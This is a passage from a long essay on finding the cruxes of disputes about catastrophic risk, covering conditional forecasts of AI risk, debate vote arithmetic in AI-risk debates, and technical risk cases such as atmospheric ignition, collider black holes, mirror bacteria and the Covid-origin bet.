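| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates make the speed of progress a good crux for many experts. Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and, for simplicity, gives slow progress the other 75%. Their overall estimate is 4%, and by the end of 2030 it will move to 10% if progress is rapid or 2% if it is slow. For this person, the question has about 8% of the maximum value of information. In the 2023 project, the best question about 2030 had 2.4% of the maximum for the median worried participant.

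A forecast question about the speed of AI progress is much less useful when two people's risk estimates are very far apart. If both put the risk at 2% given slow progress and 10% given rapid progress, their overall estimates can't differ by more than a factor of five, even if one is sure progress will be slow and the other is sure it will be rapid. A 250-fold gap must come mostly from some other disagreement, such as what they think happens after AI surpasses humans.

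The ratio between the two worlds is also smaller for later dates, falling from about twelve for 2030 to five for 2050 and 2100. Perhaps the experts think a slow decade only postpones powerful AI. If so, part of the apparent disagreement about the size of the risk is about timing.

The participants' written explanations suggest another crux. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But participants disagreed about whether smaller disasters would force governments to act before one could kill a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Since both groups expect such an event, they could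 usefully debate what governments would do after it.

These figures don't show that experts have become calmer since the 2022 tournament, where the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of about the same size by 2100. Even the panel's 10% for rapid progress is lower, but it assumes one particular scenario, while the 12% was an overall probability. The institute also recruited different people. The tournament's experts included researchers who specialize in existential risk, whereas the panel draws on a wider range of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. To find out whether experts have become more or less worried, the institute would have to ask the same people the same question again, as it did with Silver's scale.

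The latest published survey, from June and July 2026, covered benefits using the same kind of scenarios, and didn't repeat the question about catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The experts also expect about 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid. Rapid progress therefore raises both the danger and the reward, so two people who learned that it had arrived could still disagree about whether to slow it down.

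### Explaining away an answer

Even people who agree on a test in advance may not accept what it seems to show. COGITATE, a large adversarial collaboration on consciousness, is an example. Supporters of two theories settled the experiment, their predictions and the meaning of each outcome before anyone collected data. According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

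The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but it was mostly absent. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, and the researchers didn't find this either. Both groups also got some predictions right, and neither abandoned its theory.

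Critics can explain away a success in the same way. After early results became public in 2023, some news coverage favoured integrated information theory, and more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. One of their arguments was that the experiment had tested predictions with no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas. If that is true, a failed prediction wouldn't count against the theory either.

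This sort of reply can be rational. Suppose a supporter is 90% sure of a theory but only 60% sure that it implies a certain prediction. The prediction is certain to succeed if the theory is true and implies it, and has a 50% chance otherwise. If the prediction fails, the supporter's confidence in the theory should fall only to 78%, while their confidence that the theory implied the prediction should fall from 60% to 13%. This follows from the supporter's original numbers, even though it looks like an excuse to an opponent. Had the supporter been 95% sure that the theory implied the prediction, their confidence in the theory would have dropped to 31%.

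Two opponents should therefore ask each other, before the test, how sure they are that their view implies the prediction. If either is doubtful, they need a different test. A conditional forecast mostly answers this question, because a person who says "1% if the testers find these abilities, 0.1% if they don't" has already stated how much the finding would change their estimate. They can still change their mind about that later, but everyone will be able to see that they did.

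The institute could check before 2030 whether people stick to such statements by asking the 22 participants for their current estimates of the risk and how much of any change they attribute to the mathematics result. A lot has happened since 2023, so their answers wouldn't isolate the effect of a single event. But a sceptic who had expected to stay near 0.1% if the question resolved yes, but now says the proof raised their estimate to 2%, would show that people can be badly wrong about their own cruxes.

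## Public debates with a vote before and after

To find out whether people change their minds, organizers of Oxford-style debates have the audience vote on a motion before and after two teams argue for and against it. John Donvan, who moderated the American series Intelligence Squared US, told Slate (2015) that the side that gains the most percentage points wins. Suppose support for a motion rises from 30% to 40%, opposition falls from 60% to 55%, and the rest of the audience is undecided. The team arguing for the motion wins, although most of the audience still opposes it.

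Choosing the winner by the change in vote totals prevents a team from winning just because the audience already agreed with it. But that change is a poor measure of how persuasive each team was, and it doesn't show which argument persuaded anyone.

### Why popular positions tend to lose

*Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, includes one from 2018 on whether safe spaces are dangerous. Beforehand, 57% of the audience thought they were, 25% disagreed and 18% were undecided. The For team converted 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, while the Against team converted 26% of its opponents and 33% of the undecided. The Against team still won, because it gained ten points while the For team lost one. It had more opponents to convert, so 26% of them made up about 15% of the whole audience, while the 44% converted by the For team made up 11%. In five other debates,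 the winners also converted smaller shares of both opponents and undecided voters than the losers did.

The same thing can happen in a debate about extinction. If 67% of an audience believe in the threat and each team converts one opponent in ten, the believers lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3. They fall to 63.6% and lose, even though both teams were equally persuasive. To stay level, they would have to convert one opponent in five. A team that starts with no supporters can't lose, as Bryan Caplan pointed out in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* after winning a debate on immigration.

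Real debates mostly fit this arithmetic. Seven of the 88 debates began with at least 60% of the audience in favour of the motion, and the team supporting the motion lost six of them. That is a small sample, and teams opposing the motion had no such obvious disadvantage when they started far ahead. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, Robin Hanson looked at 27 debates held by one organization and found that the less popular side almost always gained a lot.

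*How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) also found that popular positions tended to lose support across 119 debates, most strongly on science and technology. On politics and economics, they were about as likely to gain support as to lose it, perhaps because people have firmer views on those subjects. The median shift towards the winning side was 15.3 points on science and technology but 7.6 on politics, and the popular side's disadvantage is smaller when fewer people switch.

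Another cause, Hanson suggests, is that giving a position half the time in a long, prominent debate makes it seem closer in plausibility to its rival. He concludes that the popular side should refuse to debate if it can do so without looking bad. This effect could be serious in a dispute about a very small risk, because equal time might leave the audience thinking the matter was close even if the right answer were one in a million.

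Organizers could instead count the share of opponents that each team converts, but *Winning a Debate* found that this replaces one bias with another. Under this rule, sides that start with at least half the vote nearly always win.

People may also change their votes because they reinterpret the motion. Caplan (Econlib, 2013) described losing a debate on the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". He suspected that many people first voted for it because they liked immigration in general, then voted against it once they realized it was meant literally. He admitted that this explanation was self-serving, and his only striking evidence was that his own teammate held the more moderate view. Still, a motion that AI "poses an existential threat" could be misread in the same way. Someone might vote yes because AI seems dangerous, then vote no on learning that "existential" refers to extinction,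 without changing any belief about AI.

### The Munk Debate on AI

On June 22, 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it. When asked whether the debate could change their minds, 92% said yes, which the moderator called a possible record.

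The voting system seems to have failed at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. Von Wendt couldn't find out how many people replied. The video of the debate gives a result of 61% to 39%, but the organizers later posted 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

We can't conclude from this that they were more persuasive. If each team had converted one in ten of the people who disagreed with it, the result would also have been 64% to 36%. The result could also have been the same without anyone changing their mind, if 50% of the motion's opponents and 44% of its supporters answered the email.

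Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change. If one person in ten on each side had switched, 10% of the audience would have changed their opinions, and the net change would still have been about three points. The published totals are compatible with anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience switching, so we don't know whether the 92% who said they were open to persuasion really were.

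The motion combined several disagreements, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in cruxes. Von Wendt summarized the speakers' positions, some of which appear here.

| | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
| Will it seek power? | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
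| Could malicious people use AI to cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | No, good people will have better AI | No, AI won't make existing threats much worse |

LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team but disagreed about whether superhuman AI was coming. Listeners would have voted against the motion whether they agreed with LeCun that it was coming but controllable or with Mitchell that it was too far off to worry about. The two groups would have needed quite different evidence to change their minds.

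LeCun's crux was probably whether anyone knows how to build a very capable AI that stays obedient. If he came to think nobody does, he would also have to give up his answer about malicious users, because good people couldn't rely on their own AI to stop them. Mitchell's crux was more likely timing, so the debaters could have asked how she could be confident that AI would remain below human level for decades. She also argued that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what we really want. The crux there is whether it would also care what we want. A reader of von Wendt's post thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to make this point.

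The speakers never stayed with one of these questions long enough to find out what would settle it. They also spent time on whether AI development should be open and whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, neither of which affects how likely extinction is.

The motion gave no deadline, and it didn't specify whether to take into account the work people will do to make AI safe. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI could be dangerous but denied that it was an existential threat, because he expected people to do that work. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would do the work. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about how dangerous AI would be without safety work than their positions on the motion suggest.

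The motion did not give a probability. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Someone who thought the risk was 1% could reasonably have voted either way. Even von Wendt, who followed the subject closely, at first reported Bengio's estimate of 10% to 50% as the probability of catastrophe. Bengio explained in a comment that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI.

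### A narrower motion at Jane Street

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated a more specific motion in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. It concerned an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly become far more capable than people. Yudkowsky argued that whoever achieves one first will quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or the first industrial nations did. Hanson argued against this.

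That motion is much closer to a crux. Someone who rejects it has less reason to fear that a single AI will take over, though they may still worry about other dangers. But nobody seems to have asked the audience whether their view of the overall risk depended on the motion.

Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards. Both lost votes, but Hanson won because he lost seven and Yudkowsky lost thirteen. Among those who took a side, Yudkowsky's share fell from 53% to 49%, a swing not much larger than the one in the Munk Debate. Hanson thought people could probably learn little about him from the win, since contrarians usually win such debates.

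The total for the two sides also fell, from 85 to 65. Some of the missing voters may have left or not voted again. If most of them became undecided, the debate mainly made people less sure of their views. That can be a good outcome when the question is hard, but it doesn't count towards winning under the debate's rule.

### What wins over an audience

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, built a statistical model to predict who had won each of 118 Intelligence Squared debates. A standard method using only features of the speakers' language, such as pronouns, questions and emotional words, was right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers also estimated how strong each topic was for each side. Three human judges who didn't know the results rated 44% of the winners' topics as strong and 30% of the losers', although they often disagreed with one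 another. What debaters talk about therefore seems to matter as well as how they say it, but "strong" here means persuasive, which doesn't guarantee that the arguments were correct.

When winners changed the topic, they moved to one that was strong for them 61% of the time, compared with 54% for losers. About a third of topics were strong for both sides, and winners often left one of these for a topic on which only they were strong. Ordinary debates may therefore be a poor way to find cruxes, because a crux between two well-informed people is likely to be a topic on which both have good arguments, and a debater who wants votes has a reason to move on from it.

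*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) found that winners in 108 debates from the same series took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the discussion than losers did. In the examples the researchers checked by hand, debaters usually did this to challenge the point. Audiences therefore seem to reward people who respond to the other side, which a search for cruxes also requires. The effect is modest. A model based on such patterns predicted the winner about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

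The quantity of information a speaker gives can also persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world championship debaters, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The study didn't test staged debates, but its results suggest that a speaker could gain votes by piling up facts, whether or not the opponents' disagreement depends on them. If so, hiding the one point that matters among ten others, as the debater in Duncan Sabien's example does, would help a debater win votes as well as avoid defeat.

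Some prominent opponents on AI risk already distrust public debates. In 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is very dangerous, to one. Pinker replied in an open letter that in-person debates are confrontational and not truth-seeking. Alexander agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

### One advocate at Harvard

At their Harvard event in March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked the audience for probabilities instead of votes. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

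Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the respondents, 33% raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and 61% gave the same answer. The changes depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
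|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers probably changed more because more of the arguments were new to them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to move up. Similarly, one reader of von Wendt's post about the Munk Debate mostly sided with LeCun and Mitchell but moved towards Bengio, because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the reader already knew and agreed with. The fall among experts is weak evidence, since it comes from two people.

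Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and see this as a sign that these people had really changed their beliefs. That may be so, but a persuasive speaker who was wrong could have the same effect. Soares co-wrote the paper and was the only advocate at the event, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about his book. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may also have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing him.

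Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the averages use the midpoint of each range. A change from 59% to 61% therefore counts as 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% counts as zero. The lowest range was "under 5%", so a sceptic's fortyfold increase from 0.1% to 4% would also count as zero. Such a survey would miss most of the changes that matter when one side's estimate is 0.1% and the other's is 25%.

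The ballot also had no question about which argument had changed people's minds. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values. Kestin and Soares suggest that this might have influenced the experts more. They could have checked by asking about each crux, but they asked only about the overall probability, people's confidence in it, and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority.

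A second advocate might have made the audience's conclusions more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people who judged a claim after watching two AI systems argue opposite sides with people who consulted a single AI adviser. About 59% to 60% of those who saw a debate moved towards the truth, depending on their prior beliefs, compared with 47% to 50% of those who consulted an adviser. The researchers could measure this because they knew which claims were true. We don't yet know whether humans will be extinct by 2100, so votes on that question can show that an audience moved but not whether it moved towards the truth.

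### Debating three claims in turn

Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show Doom Debates, tried a format closer to a premise tree on June 6, 2026, at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. He divided his case that AI will probably cause extinction into three claims and allowed about 15 minutes for each:

1. "Godlike" superintelligence is coming soon.
2. We won't align the first superintelligent AIs.
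3. Even if we do, competition between them will be lethal.

Audience members came up one at a time to challenge him. Everyone had a flag, and when about half the flags were up, the producer called the next challenger.

In the transcript that Shapira (2026) published, the first claim was too vague to argue about because nobody had written resolution criteria. One challenger doubted that the AI it described would arrive before 2032, and Shapira replied that 2032 counted as "soon". He later told another challenger that even 2050 would be "pretty soon", and they ended up mostly in agreement. If he had stated a date at the beginning, people who really disagreed with him could have used the time.

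The debate over the third claim was more useful. One challenger, William, argued that if the first superintelligent AI was aligned and had even a month's lead, it could stop dangerous rivals from appearing. Two others also questioned why there would be several competing AIs. Shapira explained that the third claim assumed at least five centres of power, each with an AI aligned to it. One challenger, Marius, objected that someone arguing for doom in three steps has to justify such an assumption. Asked whether a single winner was more likely, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and "could go either way".

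The challengers had found a candidate crux that wasn't on his list, and it is close to the motion that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2011. It probably matters more to some people than to others. Suppose two people both give the first claim a 90% chance, give the third a 50% chance if the second is false, and are certain that unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. One gives the second claim an 80% chance, so their overall estimate is 81%, and it would fall only to 72% if William convinced them that the third claim was false. The other gives the second claim a 10% chance, so their overall estimate would fall from about 50% to 9%. Shapira seems to be more like the first person, since he called the second claim "powerful on its own". The best people to debate the third claim with are those who already expect alignment to succeed.

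Nobody recorded the audience's opinions before or after the event. The flags came closest to a vote, but they only determined when a challenger had to leave. As Shapira pointed out, someone might raise a flag because they disliked his answer rather than the challenger's argument.

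## Disputes in which a technical question changed people's estimates

Some arguments about catastrophe have depended on a single technical question, and people changed their minds, or at least stopped worrying, once someone studied it. Three examples concern nuclear explosions, particle colliders and a kind of bacterium that nobody has built yet. A fourth, about the origin of Covid-19, concerns a past event, but it is the best documented because the debaters, judges and spectators published their probabilities.

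### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

While working on the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction could spread around the planet.

The crux was whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Cold air is transparent to this radiation, so most of the energy escapes without heating the next layer. Both sides of the dispute could accept that the fire would go out if the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature.

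Emil Konopinski worked on the question at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in report LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For instance, they assumed that the nuclei react every time they collide. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

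The factor of 1.6 is a small margin for a risk to the whole planet, but the exaggerations had already reduced it. The abstract, most of which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, gives two more reasons for confidence. Only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures, and in a large enough volume of hot air the electrons would lose even more energy by colliding with light. By the report's figures, the smallest volume of air that could keep burning was a sphere 57 metres in radius, and heating it would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material.

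We can't say how far anyone's estimate moved, because the report gives no probability and few of the people involved seem to have written one down. By one later account, the physicist Arthur Compton said that work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of the atmosphere catching fire. He stayed with the project, so the calculations presumably satisfied him. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, had dismissed the idea at once. In a 1991 interview, reproduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said Konopinski's work had "put the question really at rest". Yet at the first test, in July 1945, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

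Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had some doubts too. They couldn't rule out that air might burn in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated what it would take to start such a fire. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could burn under any circumstances. Even if the sea contained 20 times as much deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fuses relatively easily, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

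### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics of two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, feared that a collision might create something that would destroy the planet. It might be a black hole, a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light.

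The crux was whether collisions like those in a particle collider had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a moon, they would probably have destroyed the Moon already.

The objection to this argument is that when a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, anything it creates continues at high speed and might fly straight through the Earth or the Moon without doing harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. The Moon's survival therefore doesn't prove that a slow black hole there would be harmless.

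Physicists replied by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast-moving black hole. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, made this the last of three lines of defence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, summarize them:

1. Several physical theories predict that microscopic black holes evaporate almost immediately.
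2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth would already have trapped black holes made by cosmic rays, and they would have destroyed it if they were dangerous.
3. If they were stable and neutral, they would grow either slowly or quickly. If slowly, the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. If quickly, they would have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

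The third argument answers the objection about speed. It should reassure anyone who had accepted that objection, unless they also doubted that cosmic rays would produce enough black holes or that dense stars would trap them.

As with the bomb, hardly anyone published estimates both before and after. *Probing the Improbable* gives two upper limits on the risk from particle accelerators. A 1999 analysis put the chance that RHIC would produce dangerous strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, after correcting a mistake in the earlier reasoning. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this mistake by using the date the Earth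 formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to happen, and the Earth formed fairly late.

The limits fell 2,000-fold, but by then RHIC had been running for five years based on a flawed argument. Critics of the LHC don't seem to have published probabilities, so we can't tell whether the evidence from dense stars persuaded any of them. The question also arises again with more powerful colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They excluded stable charged black holes and again used white dwarfs and neutron stars to test the neutral ones.

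### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure of a long argument, and Ord and colleagues worked out the implications.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report can give only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability we need is

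P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

This is the weighted average we used for cruxes, with the soundness of the argument as the crux. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

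Doubts of this kind matter much less when the estimate is already high, because adding one in a million to a 10% risk makes no noticeable difference.

Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic guess for how often such arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff, who also have a strong reason to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The strange-matter analysis for RHIC had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The resulting risk of catastrophe would exceed the report's figure of two in a billion unless the chance of catastrophe given an error was below about one in 1.5 million.

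The errors may be in the arithmetic, in the model of the particular situation, or in the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science and knew that lives were at stake, but their model was wrong. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because the model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

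Ord and colleagues asked what a reader would have to believe to accept the risk from the LHC. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

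This last number is the weakest part of their case against the LHC, because a flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If a student makes a mistake in proving that a bridge will stand, the bridge is probably still fine. A physicist could reasonably say that a black hole which is stable, neutral, fast-growing and yet harmless to dense stars is so unlikely that the risk is far below 0.15% even if the safety argument is flawed. That would be an argument about P(X | ¬A), which is what Ord and colleagues wanted people to discuss. Their method won't settle the dispute, but the two sides can use it to find what they still need to argue about once the calculation is finished.

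They also answer the more general worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that even dropping a pencil is safe. A falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own paper may be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would still rise to about one in ten million.

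Using several independent arguments reduces the problem. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If both rely on the same theory, so that a flaw in the first has a one in ten chance of spoiling the second, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. This is a good reason to prefer Giddings and Mangano's three lines of defence to one very long calculation. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally.

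### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all life on Earth uses the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could endanger people, animals, plants and ecosystems.

Their crux was whether existing defences would work against mirror bacteria. Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria largely through molecules that fit together, as a hand fits a glove, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria depend on a similar fit. If mirror molecules don't fit, mirror bacteria could multiply inside bodies and in the soil with little to stop them. They would die out if enough defences work anyway, or if they can't find enough food they can use. James Smith, one of the 38, told 80,000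 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, that a mirror bacterium would only have to grow to cause harm and wouldn't need any special ability to attack its host.

Mirror bacteria don't exist, so the group couldn't experiment on them. It instead reviewed what biologists know about immunity, ecology and synthetic cells, and published a long technical report alongside *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Two of the authors write in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could resist many immune mechanisms and that someone could build them within 10 to 30 years.

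The press release, *Policy Forum* (2024), reports that the authors were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could pose such large risks but have since become "deeply concerned". Some had spent years working towards the technology and now think that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe. They gave no probabilities, so we can't express the change as a number. Scientists who give up a research goal have a reason to want the argument against it to be wrong, so this change of mind is more persuasive than most. It would be more persuasive still if we knew how many experts had looked at the same evidence and declined to sign.

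The central question remains open, and testing it directly would require building the mirror organism that the authors warn against. Biologists could test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but they would then have to extrapolate to a whole living organism. The authors asked others to look for mistakes, and *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists Manchester and Singapore among the places where they planned meetings for this in 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, a commentary by Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), discusses a biosafety and biosecurity workshop that had also taken place by October 2025.

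A critic could reject the warning by showing that some important defence doesn't depend on handedness, or that mirror bacteria would starve outside the laboratory. Another could accept the danger but disagree about which research to restrict. The authors believe a ban would have little effect on useful work, but someone who makes drugs from mirror molecules might want to know exactly what it would cover before agreeing.

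The chance that an argument is flawed affects a warning much less than a reassurance. Suppose a biologist thinks the case against mirror bacteria has an 80% chance of containing a fatal mistake, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the case is sound and zero if it isn't. The overall risk is still 2%, which is a lot to accept for an experiment with modest benefits. The biologist's doubt lowered the estimate only fivefold, whereas a far smaller doubt raised the estimate in the one-in-a-billion report a thousandfold.

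### A $100,000 debate about Covid-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to calculate probabilities for disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) gave an 89% chance that the virus had escaped by accident from research that modified viruses, and a 3.2% chance that it had passed naturally from animals to people. Peter Miller, a programmer who had researched the subject in his spare time, took the bet. He was over 90% sure that the virus hadn't come from a laboratory.

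Most of the dispute was about the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. The first five confirmed patients worked there, and about half of the next 40 had links to it. Both sides accepted these facts but disagreed about how surprising they would be if the virus had come from a laboratory. Miller argued that only one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked at the market, so a leak had about a one in 10,000 chance of showing up there first. Wilf thought a busy indoor market was a natural place for an early cluster, wherever the virus came from.

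The two men chose two judges: a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology, and an applied mathematician who had modelled viruses. Each judge received $5,000 and spent about 100 hours on the case. The three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented their arguments for an hour and a half, then took questions from the judges and each other for up to three hours. The biotechnology entrepreneur Yuri Deigin stood in for Wilf in the second session.

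In February 2024 both judges decided for Miller. They explained their decisions, one in about 10,000 words and the other in about 30,000. Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a $1,000 fee, describes the result and gives many of the published estimates in his *Practically-A-Book Review*.

| Chance of a laboratory origin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rootclaim | 89% | 94% |
| Alexander | about 50% | about 10% |
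| One viewer who wrote a review | 65–80% | under 10% |
| Prediction market on the virus's origin | about 70% | about 60% |

Undecided people changed their estimates a lot, while the loser moved slightly further from the winner's position. The market may have moved less because most traders didn't watch the debate, or because they thought Miller had argued well for a false conclusion. Viewers who write about changing their minds are also unlikely to be typical. A team of superforecasters that studied the question at about the same time put natural origin at 75%, but this is only a partial check because the debate was one of the sources they found especially interesting.

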